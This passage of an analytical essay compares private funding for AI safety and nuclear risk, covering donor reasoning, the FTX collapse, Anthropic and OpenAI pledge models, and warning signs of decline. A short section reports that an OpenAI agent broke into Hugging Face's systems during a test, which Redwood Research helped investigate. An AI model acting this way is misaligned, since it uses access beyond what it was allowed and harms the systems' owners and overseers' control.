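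If this explanation is right, such donors should prefer the nuclear work most relevant to human survival, and several have. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, gave Rutgers University nearly $3 million in 2017 to study the effects of nuclear war. Open Philanthropy later recommended about $3.1 million for research at Penn State on producing food after a global catastrophe.

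Founders Pledge applies the same logic to choosing among nuclear projects. If a terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war would kill a billion, preventing the war does as much good as preventing 10,000 attacks. By this standard, much nuclear philanthropy goes to smaller dangers. Longview says less than half of the $45 million supports the work most relevant to catastrophic risk.

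Berger put nuclear weapons in the same class as his preferred causes for extreme harm, so a lower chance of extinction does not explain why Open Philanthropy initially passed over nuclear weapons. Karnofsky prioritized AI because of the size of the stakes and how soon they might arrive, though his rough impression was that a catastrophic AI accident was not very likely. He gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, and he said he would have given the cause less priority if he had thought that chance negligible.

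His emphasis on timing may help explain why funding later grew. A donor who comes to expect powerful AI in five years instead of twenty has reason to spend more now, even if her estimate of the eventual danger stays the same.

In 2015 geoengineering was as new as AI risk, had few researchers and attracted little private money, yet only AI became a major program. Karnofsky could think of no development other than AI that was as likely to transform the world on a similar timescale, with so wide a gap between the best and worst outcomes. Both causes were new and neglected, so the difference in perceived stakes better explains why they fared so differently.

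### Whether a grant can change the outcome

Companies and governments are still deciding how to build and regulate AI, so early work might influence them for decades. Nuclear policy is controlled by nine governments whose positions were settled long ago. Coefficient Giving's nuclear review partly supports this contrast. People interviewed for the review saw few opportunities for donors to advance American and Russian arms reductions, and one former official noted that the Senate had rejected the nuclear test ban treaty although most Americans supported it.

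But the review also gave nearly the opposite reason for holding back. The American and Russian arsenals had been shrinking since the Cold War, so progress might continue without more philanthropy. That was reasonable at the time, and the world total has since fallen from about 16,300 warheads to about 12,200. It is much less reasonable now that New START has expired and China is adding roughly 100 warheads a year, so donors who stayed away for this reason should have reconsidered.

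There is also little sign that early AI donors thought AI risk was easy to influence. Karnofsky called tractability his "biggest reservation" about AI, because work on a technology that might be a century away could prove futile. Both fields struggle to learn from results. Campos and Schiff note that some of the harms AI safety groups fear may appear only in the future, which leaves the groups with little feedback on their strategies. Founders Pledge says that experts on nuclear war have almost no experience to test their theories against, and disagree even on whether a promise not to use nuclear weapons first would help.

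The funders differed more in how they treated this uncertainty. MacArthur measured its nuclear program against deadlines and left when it saw no clear path to its goal. Open Philanthropy expected many of its bets to fail and accepted that it might never know which had worked. If MacArthur had judged AI safety in 2016 by the standard it applied to its nuclear program, it would probably have found no clear path there either. Persbo and Seyle think donors must change their expectations about impact, among other things, before money returns to arms control.

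Longview disputes the idea that donors can't influence nuclear policy. It credits the Pugwash Conferences, privately funded meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, with helping to shape the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Its strategy is to have proposals ready for the rare moments when governments are willing to act. This requires patient funders, which Karnofsky thought a young AI safety field needed too.

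### Governments already pay

A donor might reasonably leave nuclear security to the governments that spend about $3 billion a year on it. Biosecurity is the best test of this explanation, because governments were spending heavily there too. Berger made biosecurity his first choice even though he knew of about $5 billion in US funding for it. He distinguished public from private money and thought a small grant might improve how a government used its much larger budget.

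The head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) told Open Philanthropy that NTI's project to return unsecured nuclear material from Serbia to Russia had led to an American program that spent billions on similar work. If so, public money can attract donors as well as discourage them. Toma argues that the $63.4 billion a year the United States was spending on nuclear weapons is a reason to give, because someone outside government has to challenge its policies.

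The explanation fits some kinds of nuclear work better than others. Coefficient's review found that securing nuclear material already received significant attention from governments and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but that governments paid little for the policy research, training, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy that foundations support.

Open Philanthropy objected to funding nuclear work because the field had too many private donors. Around 2014, nuclear risk received about 18 times as much private money as AI safety, but AI safety now receives at least 11 times as much as nuclear risk. Open Philanthropy did not shift its funding to nuclear work in response. After the collapse of FTX, whose charitable arm was going to fund Longview's nuclear program, Open Philanthropy raised its standard for new grants and concentrated on AI and biosecurity.

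Crowding can therefore explain why the funder chose AI, but not why it has stayed with AI. Either it now thinks AI is far more dangerous, or it expects an extra dollar to do more good there, or its staff and commitments have made the earlier choice hard to change. People may also still think of nuclear security as well funded, though it no longer is.

### Money and expertise from technology

The largest AI safety donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation, got their money from technology companies. Campos and Schiff trace the AI safety field to overlapping circles of futurists, effective altruists and "rationalists," a community that aims to reason more clearly and became prominent in Silicon Valley. These circles connected donors with researchers and company founders. For example, Peter Thiel, the main donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,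 met the founders of DeepMind through the institute and became the company's first investor.

People who work with software and know AI researchers may find AI risk easier to believe in and may be better able to judge technical grants. They may also hear mostly from people who agree with them. Karnofsky feared that his own organization was in an "echo chamber," so he sought out critics by asking for 35 conversations with AI researchers outside his circle, and had 25. He met fewer strong skeptics than he expected, but a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be skeptical declined to talk, so the conversations could not settle whether his fear was justified.

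The source of a fortune does not determine its use, and some technology donors have funded work on nuclear risk. The Hewlett Foundation, built on the fortune of a founder of Hewlett-Packard, gave about $4 million a year to nuclear work before it left the field. A fund created by Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, gave $1 million to $2 million. Founders Pledge raises money from technology entrepreneurs and recommends nuclear grants to them. About two-thirds of the money Coefficient directed in 2025 went to causes other than AI.

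Individual donors have also changed their priorities without a change in the source of their wealth. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, gave about $29 million of its $34 million to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. Other catastrophic risks, the category that includes nuclear war, received between $30,000 and $292,000, depending on how groups with more than one cause are counted. Nuclear work appears to have been more prominent in earlier rounds, when Tallinn's fortune already came from technology.

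Technology wealth explains how much donors give to AI safety better than it explains why they favor it over nuclear risk. If a donor gives ten times as much to AI safety as to nuclear risk, and her giving doubles along with her fortune, the gap in dollars doubles but the ratio stays at ten to one.

### Organizations that can use the money

Coefficient's $160 million grant to the AI research organization Resolution is more than three times what private donors give to reduce nuclear risk in a year. Few nuclear policy groups could spend that much well. A funder with a lot of money and few grantmakers has reason to prefer a field with large, fast-growing recipients.

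In 2015, however, this reasoning favored nuclear work. Open Philanthropy called the AI safety field "relatively thin." Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" grants, and he chose AI even though staff time was scarcer than money. Meanwhile, MacArthur was supporting dozens of established nuclear organizations. The early grants created much of the AI field's present capacity, so that capacity cannot explain why they were made.

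Nuclear groups could also use more money than they receive. In 2022, Toma listed the field's ability to absorb a large influx of money as an open question. The nuclear funders' consortium has since partly answered it, as its first call drew $68 million in promising proposals, far more than it could fund. This shows that a shortage of projects is not what stops donors from giving the next few tens of millions, though it does not show that the field could absorb $500 million a year.

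Project quality is a fairer concern. *Longview Philanthropy*, Giving What We Can's donor guide to the nuclear fund, reports Longview's view that the field is fragmented and pursues too many nonproliferation and disarmament goals. Toma expected MacArthur's exit to cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain," which would make the field even less attractive. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* concludes more hopefully from the same loss that a donor who arrives after a collapse has unusual power to redirect the remaining organizations.

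### What happened after the invasion of Ukraine

Private funding for nuclear issues was already falling when Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised the perceived danger of nuclear war. It is less clear than most accounts of the field suggest whether that funding has recovered. The yearly totals in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* end in 2021. Longview's current figure of $45 million is close to Toma's average of $47 million for 2014 through 2020, which looks like an almost complete recovery from the $30 million commonly cited after MacArthur's exit.

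In 2024 dollars, Toma's average is about $60 million and Longview's figure is about $42 million, so the field still has roughly 30% less than before. The two estimates may also count different grants. In a 2022 announcement, Longview Philanthropy quoted one total of $51.9 million for 2018 and another of $81 million, a difference larger than any plausible recovery since. The safest conclusion is that private funding has recovered slowly and only in part.

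The timing of individual decisions is better evidence of motives. Longview began considering nuclear grants in December 2021, two months before the invasion of Ukraine, because MacArthur was leaving, so it was responding to neglect of the field rather than alarm. Open Philanthropy responded in April 2022 with a grant of $500,000 over two years for Longview's program. That autumn, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* urged grantmakers not to ignore the danger, but the next sizable joint effort did not come until 2025.

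The Patient Philanthropy Fund invests donors' money so that it can step in at exceptional times. Its committee asked Founders Pledge whether MacArthur's exit was such a time, but this led only to a $2,000 grant for Toma's analysis. The fund was too small to replace MacArthur, and its committee took no strong view on whether others should.

These responses suggest that donors do not simply follow danger or neglect, since both had increased. They fit better with a focus on extinction. The invasion made nuclear war seem more likely but no more likely to kill everyone if it happened, so a donor concerned mainly with human survival could have kept funding AI. The shortfall also overstates donors' lack of interest, because the FTX bankruptcy removed money that a technology donor had been expected to provide.

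### How the explanations fit together

The most convincing explanation combines several causes from different times. Between 2014 and 2016, a funder looking for neglected dangers with enormous stakes found that AI met both criteria, while nuclear work already had donors. Technology fortunes then paid for very large grants. Those grants created organizations that could use still more money, and rapid progress in AI made the work seem urgent.

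Funding for biosecurity supports the last point. Around 2019, effective altruist donors gave about as much to biosecurity as to AI safety. In 2026, Coefficient's commitments to AI are several times its commitments to biosecurity, although the funder, its criteria and the source of its money are largely the same. Changes specific to AI must explain most of the gap.

Government spending is the weakest of the six explanations, because the same donors also funded biosecurity. The evidence also weakens the claims that donors found AI more tractable or had more AI organizations to fund at the start. Novelty explains little about the first large grants. It could have had more influence on people who began giving after ChatGPT's release, but few of them have published their reasons in comparable detail.

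Technology donors may favor AI because they sincerely believe its stakes are higher, or because they are influenced by the social circle in which that belief spread. These explanations are the hardest to separate because under either one, the donors would favor AI and keep favoring it after the field becomes crowded. Large AI safety grants from donors with no ties to technology or effective altruism would be evidence that the argument for AI's higher stakes persuades people on its merits.

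### Why governments behave differently

Little of this applies to public budgets. Berger thought philanthropy suited extreme risks because governments neglect them. He argued that most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction are not yet born, and that the benefits to living voters are spread too thinly to create a lobby. A legislator who accepts Karnofsky's argument about stakes still has to justify the spending to constituents. That is easier for nuclear security and biosecurity, because terrorism and natural pandemics threaten people who vote now.

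A foundation can leave a field because others are funding it, but a government cannot hand over its own warheads, laboratories or treaty obligations to a donor. A shortage of outside organizations also matters less to a government, because it can hire staff and build its own institute.

Private giving can still influence what governments do later. Foundation grants helped prepare the law that created Cooperative Threat Reduction, and the removal of nuclear material from Serbia became a model for a federal program. In both cases, donors had paid to develop the idea, and officials adopted it because it served national security, without needing to share the donors' reasons for choosing the cause.

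## Whether AI safety funding will fade

The number of foundations working on nuclear issues fell by two-thirds in the decade after 1984. A similar decline could happen in AI safety, since Manifund's main table lists only 13 funders and one of them supplies most of the money. But the founders and employees of AI companies have promised much of their new wealth to charity, and even a small share of it would exceed everything donors now give to AI safety.

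### Reasons to expect a decline

AI safety has already lost one major donor. FTX launched its Future Fund in February 2022 to support AI safety and other causes, and the fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year (EA Forum, *Future Fund*). It had granted around $100 million when FTX collapsed in November. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that the fund's staff resigned and warned that many grants they had committed were in doubt.

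After FTX collapsed, some university researchers never received the money they had been promised, and others tried to repay grants before a court could order it, according to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Under US law, a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made in the 90 days before it filed. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes a letter asking recipients to return FTX's payments by the end of February 2023. FTX had until November 2024 to file claims, so grantees faced almost two years of uncertainty over money they might already have spent on salaries.

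AI safety recovered because Coefficient Giving did not depend on FTX, while Longview's nuclear program had no second donor of that size.

Donors may also lose patience if they see no clear results, as MacArthur did with its nuclear program. If no AI catastrophe happens, donors will not know whether their grants prevented one. Coefficient accepted that uncertainty, but newer donors may not. Public attention could also fade, as attention to nuclear war did in the late 1980s.

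Some smaller funders have already cut back. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Manifund reports that the fund's managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. Several of the managers are still making grants through other funds, so the closure is only weak evidence that donors are losing interest.

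### Reasons to expect it to last

Companies keep releasing more capable AI models, and the models' failures give donors new reasons for concern. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during a test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI then promised $1 billion to help protect essential services from cyberattacks.

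Customers want reliable systems, so companies have a commercial reason to keep paying for some safety work. Outside researchers have benefited less from this. OpenAI's promise consists of AI tools, training and technical help for the operators of essential services. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which does pay independent researchers, has raised just over $10 million since 2023 from four large AI companies and several philanthropic partners. The fund named no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down.

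New legal duties have a similar limit, because they do not require anyone to fund outside research. They should still make safety work inside companies more durable, since a company that risks a fine under the EU's AI Act has to keep testing its models even when investors would rather cut costs.

New donors are a better reason to expect AI safety grants to last. In September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. The Astralis Foundation aims to grant $100 million in 2027. Much larger sums could come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

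### The July 2026 inflow model

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how much of this wealth might reach AI safety by 2035. The two main inputs are the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, valued at $221.5 billion, and $78.3 billion of Anthropic founders' equity. The model reduces these sums in steps, using estimates of how much the owners can turn into cash, how much they will pay out each year, and how much of that will go to AI safety.

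In the base case, these sources provide $0.41 billion in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028, then stay near that level each year through 2035. The jump comes from an assumption that both holdings become much easier to sell in 2028. Anthropic's founders provide more than half of the money even though their pool is much smaller than the Foundation's, because in the model 4.7% of their pool goes to AI safety each year, compared with 1.4% of the Foundation's.

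Using "a scenario model, not a forecast," PierreChuzeville estimates that the AI safety field could use only $0.92 billion well in 2028. The rest of the money would have to wait, go elsewhere or pay for training and new organizations. The unused money would total about $20 billion by 2032, and from 2033 the field could use all the money available each year.

The model's baseline of $220 million for 2025 is less than half the roughly $500 million that other counts support. With the higher baseline, the inflow in 2028 would be about 14 times the 2025 level instead of 31 times.

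The estimate of how much the field can use also looks too low. Funders already expect to commit well over $1 billion in 2026, although some of that money will pay for later years. If the field's capacity grew from a baseline of $500 million by the model's factor of 4.2, it could use about $2.1 billion in 2028, which is still less than a third of the projected inflow.

The figure for 2027 does not predict a collapse from 2026, because the model leaves out Coefficient and the other existing donors.

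### Anthropic's filing and the OpenAI Foundation's grants

Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing showed that its seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth about $79 billion at the latest private price. The model's figure is almost the same. In November the company sold shares at $83 each, which raised the pledge's value to $112 billion.

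The OpenAI figure may be too high. It equals 26% of $852 billion, OpenAI's valuation in an earlier funding round. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* puts the stake at $180 billion, or about 21% of the same valuation, perhaps because new investors diluted the stake. The table applies both changes and keeps the model's other assumptions.

| Billions of dollars a year from 2028 | July model | With the later values |
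|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders | 3.68 | 5.26 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 3.17 | 2.58 |
| Total | 6.84 | 7.84 |

The total rises by 15% only if the owners give as the model assumes. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the founders' pledges are not legally binding and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Most of their shares could stay locked up until November 2027, which fits the model's jump in 2028. The founders can give away up to 98% of their shares without losing their say in running the company, so fear of losing control should not deter them. But chief executive Dario Amodei presented the pledge mainly as a response to the concentration of wealth, so AI safety may get a small share.

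Anthropic's employees could give sooner. The model includes a $10.9 billion estimate of their pool but leaves it out of the main result. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. Together, the two are worth about $70 billion at the share price of November 23. If 5% of that went to AI safety over ten years, the field would gain $350 million a year, about as much as Coefficient gave it in 2025.

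Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. They may then put the shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare hoping for some of the money. Anthropic has also put 5% of its stock, worth about $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund, but it has not said when the fund will start making grants.

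The OpenAI Foundation's record gives more reason for doubt. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Nearly all of that, $40.5 million, went to community organizations, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI only completed the restructuring that created the stake in October 2025.

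The Foundation has since sped up its grantmaking. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from December 2026, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out hundreds of millions. The grants it has announced are mostly for other causes, including more than $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

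Work on controlling AI models is one of four areas in the Foundation's AI resilience program. Even if that area received all of the program's planned $130 million, that would be 4% of the model's forecast of $3.17 billion a year. To reach that forecast, the Foundation would have to give AI safety about twice what it now approves each year for all causes.

### When AI companies' shares pay for AI safety

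TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, relies on money from Coefficient, whose funds come from a Facebook fortune. But the next wave of grants would come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies such groups examine.

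Anthropic's share price fell from $97.17 at the close of its first trading day to $87.64 two trading days later. The drop reduced the value of the founders' pledge by about $13 billion, roughly 26 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2025. OpenAI's value could also fall. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was the same in November as in September and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

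The effect on safety would depend on why share prices fell. If AI progress stalled, safety research would become less urgent. But a serious accident could sharply reduce a company's value just as the need for outside research grew. A price war could also reduce profits while more people used the technology.

Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares early and investing the money elsewhere. A coalition of critics wants the OpenAI Foundation to do so in case AI valuations collapse, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, presents the Foundation's stake in the company as an advantage, because it will have more to give if OpenAI succeeds. He is right about the potential gain, but research groups need steady funding even when the company does badly.

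The source of the money may also affect what grantees choose to study. A regulation that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would reduce the founders' pledge by about $11 billion. A researcher who hopes for a grant from them might avoid proposing such a rule, even if no donor objected. This influence is hard to detect because research that was never proposed leaves no record. Nuclear philanthropy had less of this problem because Carnegie's fortune came from steel and MacArthur's from insurance, so neither foundation depended on governments buying more warheads.

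Some funders have taken precautions. When Coefficient invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. AsiaOne reports that Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, moved their own Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so they would not profit from it. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Such rules will cost more to keep if AI wealth comes to dominate the field's funding.

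### What made some nuclear funding last

Nuclear security programs outlived public alarm partly because permanent agencies ran them and IAEA members had to pay their dues. Jobs at the NNSA's laboratories also give local legislators a reason to protect the laboratories. Most of those jobs depend on weapons work, but nonproliferation programs benefit from being at the same laboratories. These protections have kept the programs running but have not ensured that their budgets grow. The IAEA's budget has been frozen, and the DNN account is shrinking.

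AI safety has weaker equivalents:

| What sustains nuclear funding | Nearest equivalent for AI safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent agencies | UK AI Security Institute, US center, EU AI Office | Britain's institute has no statutory power to test models, and the US center has a very small budget |
| Treaty duties and dues | EU AI Act | Applies only to models on the EU market and does not fund independent research |
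| Laboratory jobs | AI testing at the NNSA's laboratories | A small part of their work |

According to TNW, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the American and British institutes have also struggled to keep staff. He sees philanthropy as paying for public goods until regulators are ready.

Governments paid to secure nuclear material but left outside experts dependent on foundations. AI safety could similarly end up with permanent government testing and very little independent research.

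An endowment would be the closest private equivalent to a permanent agency. If donors put $5 billion, a quarter of the model's unused money, into a diversified endowment that paid out 4% a year, it would provide $200 million each year. But most of the money would be unavailable in the next few years, when donors who expect powerful AI soon think it would do the most good.

### Early signs of fading

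Total spending will be slow to reveal a decline, because some grants made in 2026 will pay for work through 2028 or 2029. Less press coverage would also be a poor warning, since AI safety funding grew for years before ChatGPT made the subject famous. These signs would be more useful:

- **Falling commitments.** Coefficient's new commitments drop for two years in a row. A single lower year would mean little after the large multi-year grants of 2026.
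- **Smaller renewals.** Established groups such as Redwood and Epoch AI get less when their current grants end, and no other donor makes up the difference.
- **Unspent pledges.** Anthropic's founders and employees keep their shares after they are free to donate them, or leave the money in donor-advised funds.
- **A shift in purpose.** Funders report steady totals for "AI safety" or "AI resilience" while more of the money goes to health, jobs or ordinary cybersecurity.
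- **Temporary public money.** Britain spends the extra £120 million it promised in October and then returns its institute to £60 million a year, or Congress leaves the American center at $10 million.
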